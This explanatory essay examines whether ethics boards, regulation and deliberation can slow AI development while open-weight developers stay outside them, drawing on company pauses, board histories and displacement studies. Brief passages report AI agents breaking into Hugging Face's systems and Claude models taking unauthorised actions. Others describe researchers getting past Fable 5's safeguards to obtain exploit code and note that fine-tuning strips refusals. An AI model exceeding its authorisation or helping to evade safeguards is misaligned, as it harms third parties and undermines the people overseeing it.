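# Can ethics boards, regulation and deliberation slow AI development when open-source developers are outside them?

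## What is the argument, and what would count as slowing AI down?

Proposals to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on three instruments. A company can set up an ethics board, a body inside or attached to the firm that reviews its conduct and sometimes has the power to stop a product. A government can regulate, for instance by requiring safety tests or capping the computing power a project may use. The public or a profession can deliberate, which takes time and may end in a moratorium. Each instrument adds time, cost or a required approval to the development of a new system.

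An ethics board or regulator can slow only the developers who answer to it, and a good deal of AI development happens elsewhere. Several companies, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and modify the model without asking permission.

A common objection to slowing down is therefore that careful developers would wait while everyone else carried on. In July 2026, Axios reported American fears that a unilateral slowdown would hand the lead to China, whose open-weight models put advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. The article, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, appeared after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had petitioned for the means to slow the field. *Risk of AI deceleration*, a post on the Effective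 Altruism Forum, applies the same objection to governments and to committees modelled on the boards that approve research on human subjects. It argues that nobody can stop AI research and that suppression would at best confine it to what fits in "a wealthy person's basement".

### Where the case for slowing down comes from

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made an early full case for delay in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She observed that people who feared extinction from AI had spent some fifteen years trying to design a safe superhuman system and had hardly considered trying to prevent the dangerous one. She argued mostly that delay gives time for safety research to continue, governments to change, and public opinion to shift, which can happen fast, as it did in February 2020. She was tentative about whether any particular measure was a good idea, and mainly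 claimed that people had dismissed the whole subject on poor grounds.

One of those grounds was that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Grace replied by listing cases where people had. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed some 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even though countries never explicitly agreed not to. Neglect also slows technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that economic incentives are weaker than people think.

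Some also dismissed slowing AI down as futile. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who held that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. This is the same objection as the one about open-source developers, except that here a rival company carries on the work. Grace answered that a couple of extra years might well be worth having. She suspected that the dismissal came from a bad habit of treating a rule as worthless if it misses some dangerous projects, and countered that "things in the real world often come down to actual finite quantities". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues that even limited or temporary success can make a significant difference, while granting that restraint has real drawbacks.

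Grace also questioned whether rivalry makes restraint irrational, using a small game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe, in which each player loses ten units and nothing is taken. When both hold back, both get 0. When only one builds, the builder can expect −1 and the other player −10. When both build, each can expect −6. The best choice is to do whatever the other player does. If the risk of catastrophe is low enough, building is the better choice whatever the other player does, and if it is high enough, holding back is. Grace made up the numbers, so the game cannot show which situation the world is in, but it shows that rivalry alone does not have to lead to a race. The game also assumes two players who can talk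 to each other, which fits two governments much better than thousands of strangers with a downloaded model.

Her historical list has a similar weakness. Under her later post *We can prevent progress*, one commenter objected that none of the examples combined all the difficulties of AI: no scientific consensus on the danger, massive economic costs, and a need for fast global coordination. Another replied that the lack of consensus only means the argument has not been won yet. A difference that matters more for open models is that each new reactor or batch of vaccine needs money, materials and a site that an inspector can visit, while copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Grace was writing shortly before Meta's first LLaMA model made it popular to run language models at home.

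### The argument in steps

Written out, the objection has three premises, though people usually state only the first two:

1. Ethics boards, regulation and deliberation delay the organisations they bind.
2. Much AI development happens among people whom they do not bind.
3. Those people would carry on at much the same speed, and their work would stand in for whatever the bound organisations put off.

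Conclusion: the delay achieves little overall.

Each premise is a factual claim that needs its own evidence. Company records and release dates can show whether a board or a rule ever delayed or stopped anything. Measuring how much development is outside their control requires counting the developers who train capable models and identifying which country's laws apply to them. The claim that outside developers would continue anyway is causal, and testing it requires estimating what they could build without the leading developers' models to learn from.

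The conclusion needs all three premises. If boards and rules delay nobody, they fail for reasons unrelated to open developers, and the obvious remedy is a stronger board or a stricter rule. If nearly every capable developer is within their reach, delaying those developers delays the whole field. Any one country's rules seem unlikely to reach that many. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei of 16 models that ten Chinese companies launched in September 2026 alone. And if outsiders depend on the leaders, they slow down when the leaders do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that China would slow down if American companies did, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal.

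Even if all three premises hold, how much a rule slows AI depends on how long it delays a company compared with how far behind open developers are. Suppose a company would finish a system today without the rule, and open developers, working independently of the company, would take seven months to build it. Seven months is the average lag of Chinese models behind the American frontier, a figure that ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* takes from the research group Epoch. If the rule holds the company up for three months, the system first exists three months later than it would have. If the rule holds the company up for two years, the system is only seven months late, and open developers then lead for seventeen months. Neither rule changes the date when anyone can download such a system. The objection is therefore weak against a short delay that gives a company time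 for tests, but much stronger against a long delay or any attempt to keep a capability out of general circulation.

### Advance, release and use

"Slowing AI" can mean at least three things: slowing the advance of the most capable models, delaying their release to the public, or slowing their spread and use among businesses, governments and everyone else. For that reason, the policy researchers Fist and Khan begin *Should we pace AI self improvement* by asking what "pacing" means.

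Measures to slow the advance of AI restrict the inputs to training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of controls on chips, computing clusters and supply chains that would prevent training runs above an agreed size. 80,000 Hours (2026), an organisation that gives career advice on large-scale risks, describes a limit on the computing power used to train any single model, which governments would raise slowly. It also describes checkpoints at which the developer of a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability would have to show that it could control the model before making it more capable. People could keep using today's chatbots as they do now under all of these measures.

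In one scenario that ChinaTalk examines, companies keep building models but delay releasing each one while they test it for longer. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as ever. The company can still use the unreleased model to help develop its successor.

Some measures would affect the use of AI but do little to slow its development. In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering one such measure, a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opposed it. Its chief worry was that an authoritarian government might build the strongest models, which a ban on use by American businesses would not affect. Nor would the ban stop criminals, since they seldom operate as legitimate American businesses. Chinese laboratories would continue to train and publish models. Some advocates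 of openness want rules on use because such rules leave development alone. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) favours regulating high-risk applications and warns that controls on development could concentrate power.

Use of AI can also grow while advances in its capabilities slow. According to The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026), 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, yet generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. Companies that could do so much more with existing models do not need a stronger one soon. Many supporters of pacing want this combination of wider use and slower advances. Zvi says in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that almost everyone who signed the employees' letter wants better chatbots, medicine and science, but not superintelligence in 2027. Others would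 restrain both use and advances. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof would combine limits on computing power for AI research with a tax on deploying models above a certain capability.

Open models weaken these measures to different degrees. Delaying a release serves little purpose once somebody else publishes equally good weights. Restrictions on use are hard to enforce against people running a model on their own machines. But outsiders can undo a delay in advancing AI capabilities only if they can train a model as strong as the one held back.

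### Who can do what

Making a model starts with pretraining. The developer collects an enormous amount of text and other data and has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment, adjusting the weights after each error. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, this takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers and on tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass a test, and reinforces the attempts that succeed. Leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest collections of these tasks, and ChinaTalk notes that the sellers often offer them more widely and far more cheaply some months later.

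At release, the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through its own service or a licensed host. An open-weight developer uploads the weights, and anyone with the hardware can then host the model, meaning run it for users. The hardware can be a serious obstacle. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) reports that two of the strongest open-weight models of summer 2026, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Qwen3.8-Max from Alibaba, have more than two trillion weights each. At one byte per weight, such a model fills over two terabytes of memory and needs a cluster of servers, so hobbyists mostly run smaller models.

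Small teams are most effective at fine-tuning, which means training published weights a little further on a modest set of examples. This can give a model a new skill or remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests, at a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments made between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. Members adapted models, assembled datasets, and wrote software for testing models and running them efficiently. One forum cannot represent all volunteers, and the discussions predate the models of 2026. But the pattern fits earlier research cited in the paper, which found that even the most open releases leave research and development out of most people's reach, because it still takes a datacentre.

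Open-source software depends on donated labour, as Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, and programmers need little besides time to contribute. Training a model also requires paying for hardware and electricity, so small developers build on models that companies give away. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which cites the ATOM report on open models, 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations were based on Alibaba's Qwen models in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024.

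The forum post's example of a wealthy person's basement therefore supports a weaker claim than its author may have intended. Someone could fine-tune models and write tools in a basement, but could not pretrain a frontier model there.

### What "open" means

The word "open" came to AI from software, and it creates some misleading expectations. Open-source software is code that its licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute, and a programmer can use that code to rebuild the program on an ordinary computer. A file of model weights is closer to a finished program than to its source code, although an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August presents open-weight models as successors to the open-source tradition. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* explains that others can run an open-weight model, while a truly open-source one also lets them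 build something similar themselves.

A fully open model is released with its weights, its training code, and its training data or a thorough description of the data. GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research collective EleutherAI, was an early example. James Landay of Stanford HAI wants this to be the standard, and says of releasing weights alone, "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." Lee and colleagues found that some users of r/LocalLLaMA were purists who insisted on everything needed to rebuild a model, while others were pragmatists who were glad of any release they could use. The pragmatists' definition matters most to whether AI can be slowed down, because published weights are enough to run and modify a model, and no developer can recall them. Publishing the data and code as well lets others repeat the training if they can pay for the chips.

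"Open-source developers" covers two very different groups. The first is companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which have offices, payrolls and large stocks of chips. No American ethics board or regulator supervises them, but the Chinese government can. The second is volunteers who modify models such as Alibaba's Qwen at home. Almost no one sees what they do, but they cannot train Qwen's successor.

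## Do ethics boards slow the companies that have them?

A company normally creates its own ethics board, writes the board's rules and pays its members, so whether the board can delay a product depends on how much power the company was willing to give it. Even so, people who object to slowing AI down usually accept that boards delay the companies they bind, and go straight to the developers outside them.

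### What a board needs before it can delay anything

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices a company faces when it sets up a board. Four of these choices largely determine whether the board can delay anything: who appoints the members, what information they get, whether the company must follow their decisions, and who can dissolve the board.

A company's directors often pick the first members of its ethics board, as they did at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment. Meta used a separate formation committee for its Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. Boards usually choose later members themselves. Schuett and colleagues think this makes a board more independent, because a company that kept filling the seats could change the board's direction over time.

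Employees who sit on an internal board know whom to ask and how the company works. Outsiders may wait longer for information, and many give the job little time. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, with occasional contact in between, and Google planned four for its council. A board also cannot respond properly to an emergency if it can meet only when the company asks.

Ethics boards rarely have binding power over a company. In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board was the only one whose decisions were binding, and its power covered the moderation of posts, not the development of AI models. A company can sign a contract with an external board that is a separate legal entity and promise to follow its decisions. The board still cannot force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. Members of an advisory board can still publish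 their objections or resign. Employees can threaten to leave in support of the board, and shareholders can put pressure on the company.

Senior management can disband an internal board at any time, and its members are employees who may suffer for opposing a profitable product. An external board has better protection, but Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to create one because it would limit the company's own power.

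Whether a board slows its company also depends on what happens when the board fails to decide. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too large a majority or quorum can bias a board towards inaction. Inaction holds up a product if the board must approve the launch, but not if the launch goes ahead unless the board objects. Research on human subjects already needs a committee's approval, and the paper suggests that an AI board could review model releases in a similar way. A company that wanted its board to slow it down would therefore make approval a condition of release.

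### What the boards have done

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019. The council had eight members and could only advise. Employees petitioned against two of the appointments, and another member resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google shut it down one week after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything.

Axon's board lasted three years. Axon paid each of its eleven members $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. In June 2022 Axon announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools, without first consulting the board, and nine members resigned. Axon put the drone on hold within days of announcing it. The resignations and the public outcry may have caused a delay that the board could not have ordered. Later that year Axon set up a new council, which comments on a limited number of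 products "through a racial equity and ethics lens".

OpenAI's board of directors had far more power than either of these bodies. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's directors still controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November they removed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and stepped down. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

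The directors never said that they had acted to slow development, so the episode is weak evidence about what a board would do about a dangerous model. It is better evidence of who holds power in such a company. Schuett and colleagues had listed employees' threats to leave as one thing that could make a company listen to its ethics board. At OpenAI, employees used that threat against the board, which lost despite its clear legal authority.

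Anthropic and OpenAI later described arrangements meant to be sturdier. Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees were to have no financial stake in the company and to elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. However, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees would affect a training run only indirectly, through the directors they choose. In September 2024, OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the more direct power to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That power would not stop OpenAI from training a model or using it internally.

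### Reputation and restraint

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical principles or a board mainly to improve its image. Schuett and colleagues take the charge seriously, noting that a company could appoint celebrities for publicity and that a board advising the directors will achieve little if the directors care mostly about profit or prestige. A board could even do harm if other teams relied on its review and checked their own work less thoroughly. Axon fits the criticism well, since it had the benefit of an ethics board for three years but did not consult it on a plan as contentious as armed drones in schools.

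The main reply is that an advisory board does its useful work before the public sees a product. According to Schuett and colleagues, an internal review committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Microsoft's advisory committee brings engineers into its working groups, where they can hear objections while a product is still easy to change. A board can also recommend a staged release, in which a company publishes a smaller model first and larger ones only if nobody seriously misuses it. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way.

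This reply is plausible but hard to check from outside. A mass resignation makes the news, but when a company changes a product after private advice, outsiders see only the finished product. The public record therefore probably makes advisory boards look less useful than they are. Still, the reply is mostly about how companies release products, and both AlphaFold and GPT-2 were released. Such advice can make a release safer and somewhat later without much effect on how fast the company builds its next model.

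### The delays of 2026

The companies imposed much larger delays on themselves in 2026. On 7 August OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, because after testing it the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described this as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development for security reasons. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), the worry was that Astra might find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI also delayed the model's wider release.

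Eleven days later OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while the company checked its safeguards with smaller-scale training and tests. According to the company's account in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), stricter security had required substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research, and OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads to safer systems. OpenAI also said that a new monitoring system added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watched. The company expected its safety, security and research teams to pause any activity that set off a serious alert if they could not show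 within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Anthropic paused some of its training that summer after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

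On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted better protection against theft of its weights and more reliable behaviour from its models, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another while it continued testing.

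WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leads in AI are short. By his account, American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The delay uses up about a fifth of the lead if that lead is seven months, the average lag that Epoch found. Anthropic may also lose more progress than it would have from a delay of the same length in the past. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the company would make about as much progress on those tasks in six weeks of late 2026 as in twelve weeks of late 2025.

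The effect on the finished model could be smaller, though. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). When large-scale training begins, Anthropic may have better methods than it would have had in November.

Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to give people time to examine the model before using it to build its successor. Work on safety and security is exempt. The wait can delay the successor by about two weeks at most, and by less if researchers keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

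### Who decided

Altman announced the August pause in a post on X, and Amodei announced the November delay in an essay. Both presented the decision as their company's own choice, but it is unclear whether directors or a safety committee approved it beforehand. Altman wanted the whole industry to coordinate on safety standards, but ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted independently for the time being. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's measures "voluntary and unilateral".

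OpenAI's reasons were a security incident and its own risk policy. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra then appeared to be close to the highest cyber risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents, but Amodei said its November delay did not and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

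Employees may have influenced these decisions too. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of the employees' petition for the means to slow the field. One popular commentator on X asked whether the pauses were a success for the campaign, and added that next time the companies should act before they lost control of anything. The petition's effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents, which happened at about the same time. The incidents probably mattered more at OpenAI, since it first stopped the systems that could run code or reach the internet.

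Unlike the boards, the managers who made these announcements knew what the models had done, could stop a training run immediately, and couldn't be removed for being inconvenient, at least in the short term. But they could also end the pause whenever they chose. Internal safety teams have less protection. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each area of risk now reported to its head of safety.

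### Whether anyone can check

Outsiders can't easily verify a delay that management controls. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about the November announcement, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. A month later, after the company had gone public, Amodei presented the same delay as safety leadership. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing new models, on 22 September and 9 November.

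The blogger concedes that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because false statements to investors in the prospectus would carry legal risk. It is less clear how much the company gave up. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the essay, although a major index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The blogger also recalls Amodei's statement in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. If so, the delay that set Anthropic back most that year got less publicity than the six-week one, which is evidence against the theory that it delays models for show.

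Outside evaluators could settle some of these doubts. In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, people from other organisations who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI made the same commitment. By mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

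Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly challenge them without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's staff therefore get much better information than the part-time members of Axon's board did. They could in principle confirm when a training run began, or whether researchers had respected the 14-day wait. But they cannot stop a model, and the companies choose who evaluates them. A Reuters report carried by CNA found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. In *On Dario’s Second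 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says he thinks the companies are doing something good but giving less than the employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

An evaluator of this kind slows a company only if its findings embarrass managers into waiting or give them a reason to wait. The companies promote the arrangement as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down.

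### When rivals do not wait

A company can also decide in advance when it will stop delaying a model. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Firstpost reports that earlier versions required the company to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities outran its safety controls. The February 2026 version dropped that requirement. Anthropic would now delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios, as quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

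Anthropic had changed a promise before. In its 2023 policy, it sorted models into safety levels and promised to define each level before reaching the one below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's protections without defining the fourth in the detail it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete replied that the detailed tests for warning signs were still missing.

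In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Such clauses are defensible, because once anyone can get a dangerous capability elsewhere, a careful company that keeps waiting prevents little harm and loses money and influence. But each company judges for itself whether its rivals have gone far enough to free it from its promise. If two companies have such clauses, a release by one can lead the other to loosen its rules, and the second company's next release can then lead the first to loosen its own.

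Open-weight models could easily trigger either clause. A strong one shrinks the leader's lead, and because users can fine-tune away its refusals, it may well count as a system without comparable safeguards. Open developers could therefore weaken a company's restraint without ever matching the model it was holding back. Anthropic's wording leaves the company to decide whether an average lag of seven months counts as a significant lead.

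So far, Anthropic's written rules have been a poor guide to what it does. It delayed its next model in November 2026, nine months after removing the requirement to pause, when American rivals were only a few months away by Amodei's estimate. This suggests its managers were willing to accept some competitive disadvantage when no rule required it. Without such a rule, other managers, or the same ones under more pressure, could decide differently. Amodei has argued that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants Congress to give regulators the power to block training and deployment.

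## Does regulation slow AI development, or move it elsewhere?

A regulator with the powers Amodei wants would not depend on a company's goodwill, and no company could disband it. But its authority would still have limits, usually a border or a legal definition. When a government restricts AI, some of the development or use it stops may resume among people the restriction doesn't cover. This is called displacement. A customer can displace use by switching to a foreign model. Displacing development, for example by moving a company's training runs abroad, is much harder.

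### How much displacement takes away

The formula below is a simple illustration, not an established model:

net reduction = share of activity covered × cut within that share × (1 − fraction displaced)

Suppose a rule covers 80 of every 100 units of an activity and stops half of those, or 40. If 30% of the stopped activity, or 12 units, reappears among people the rule does not cover, the total falls by 28. The strongest form of the objection about open-source developers is that nearly all the stopped activity reappears elsewhere, in which case the rule achieves almost nothing however strict it is.

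The formula leaves out time, so it gives the same result for a two-week pause as for a permanent ban. It also leaves out quality, so an hour's work with a weak model counts the same as an hour with a strong one. The displaced fraction can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If a restriction frightened customers into funding foreign rivals, the fraction could exceed 1, and at 1.2 the same rule would increase total activity by 8%. If outsiders learn from the restricted companies' models, they may slow down too, and the fraction would be negative.

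Use and development also need separate estimates of the fraction that moves elsewhere, because a customer can switch chatbots within minutes but few developers outside the regulation can train a frontier model. Most of the evidence on displacement concerns use.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Because the ban was sudden and applied in only one country, economists could compare Italians with their neighbours.

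Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records of over 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured the change in activity in Italy after the ban and subtracted the change in Austria and France over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all three countries. The chance that an Italian programmer released a new version of some software fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose in Italy, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably lost time finding ways around the ban.

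The 50% figure is a small absolute change, because programmers in the sample published a new version on only about 2.4% of days. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change. The ban also had no detectable effect on programmers who listed no employer or other organisation.

A year later the same economists replaced the paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and reached a different result. They used over 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes). Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the two business days after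 the ban. ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing them down, or the tool may have distracted them.

Programmers had plenty of substitutes for ChatGPT. The ban did not cover GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained available. Guides to evading the ban appeared online. Many employers forbid workarounds such as virtual private networks on company devices, so some people probably went without ChatGPT, but a large share of use probably shifted to substitutes or workarounds.

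The ban shows much less about AI development. OpenAI did not have to stop training models, and the Italian programmers were mostly using AI to write software, not building AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not tell which projects belonged to companies and which to volunteers. The ban also lasted less than a month, which was too short to show whether Italian companies would eventually build their own models or move elsewhere.

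### Apps after Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a better comparison for AI development, because it bound people who were making products. The EU passed the law in April 2016 and began applying it on 25 May 2018. Developers of mobile apps had to get users' consent to process their data, let users see and erase it, and build data protection into their apps from the start. They faced fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever was larger.

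*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, though many of the missing apps would probably have been obscure anyway. Developers cannot predict which apps will catch on, so a rule that discourages launches prevents some successful apps as well as failures.

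Janßen and her colleagues explain the fall with a simple model in which a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of making it. GDPR raised the cost and reduced the revenue, since developers could do less with users' data, so apps that had barely been worth making no longer were. In a survey of 650 German developers in October 2019, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed anyone who had already left the business, so it may understate the damage.

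The apps that remained asked for less private information, although this partly continued an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how users choose apps to estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%. That figure does not include the value of greater privacy.

GDPR also limited displacement in a way that Italy's ban could not, by applying to any company that processes EU residents' data, wherever the company is based. A developer could not escape it by moving to California while keeping European customers. This broad reach also weakens the study, because with so few apps outside it, the researchers had no good comparison group and relied heavily on what changed when GDPR took effect. Anything else that affected the app market in mid-2018 could account for part of the fall.

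A law like GDPR would discourage small AI businesses much more than the leading laboratories, because compliance has a fixed cost. An app that earns a few hundred euros a year is not worth a lawyer's fee, but a company that expects billions from its next model will pay for a large compliance department and carry on. Volunteers who publish a modified model for free have no revenue to cover the cost, so they would probably either stop or ignore the law, unless it exempted open models, as some AI laws do.

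### Late launches in Europe

Some AI companies have responded to European rules by launching products later in Europe. In June 2024, Meta postponed the EU launch of its assistant, Meta AI, after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. A text-only version arrived in March 2025, about eighteen months after the assistant first appeared in the United States. Apple said the same month as Meta's postponement that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. American iPhone owners got the first features in October 2024 and Europeans got them in April 2025.

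Meta also withheld an open-weight model from the EU, though only in its terms of use. The terms for Llama 4, published in April 2025, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with them. Model weights are easy to copy across borders, however, so such terms are likely to deter a company with a legal department more than someone running a model at home.

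These launches are evidence about availability in one market. Meta and Apple still built the products and sold or gave them to people elsewhere, while Europeans waited five to 18 months. The companies had also been lobbying against the rules they blamed for the delays, and only they know whether a launch would have been ready sooner without those rules.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

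The United States restricted much stronger models in June 2026, with very little warning. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI that ruled out any mandatory federal licence for releasing a model. Ten days later his Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused many requests about computer security. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners who would use it to defend computer systems.

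On 12 June, a letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it could have slowed the company's research as well as its sales. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that earlier American export controls had focused on chips and the tools behind AI, not on access to the models themselves. Anthropic had to comply immediately and had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

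The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and warned that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company wanted any such order to follow a transparent process set out in law.

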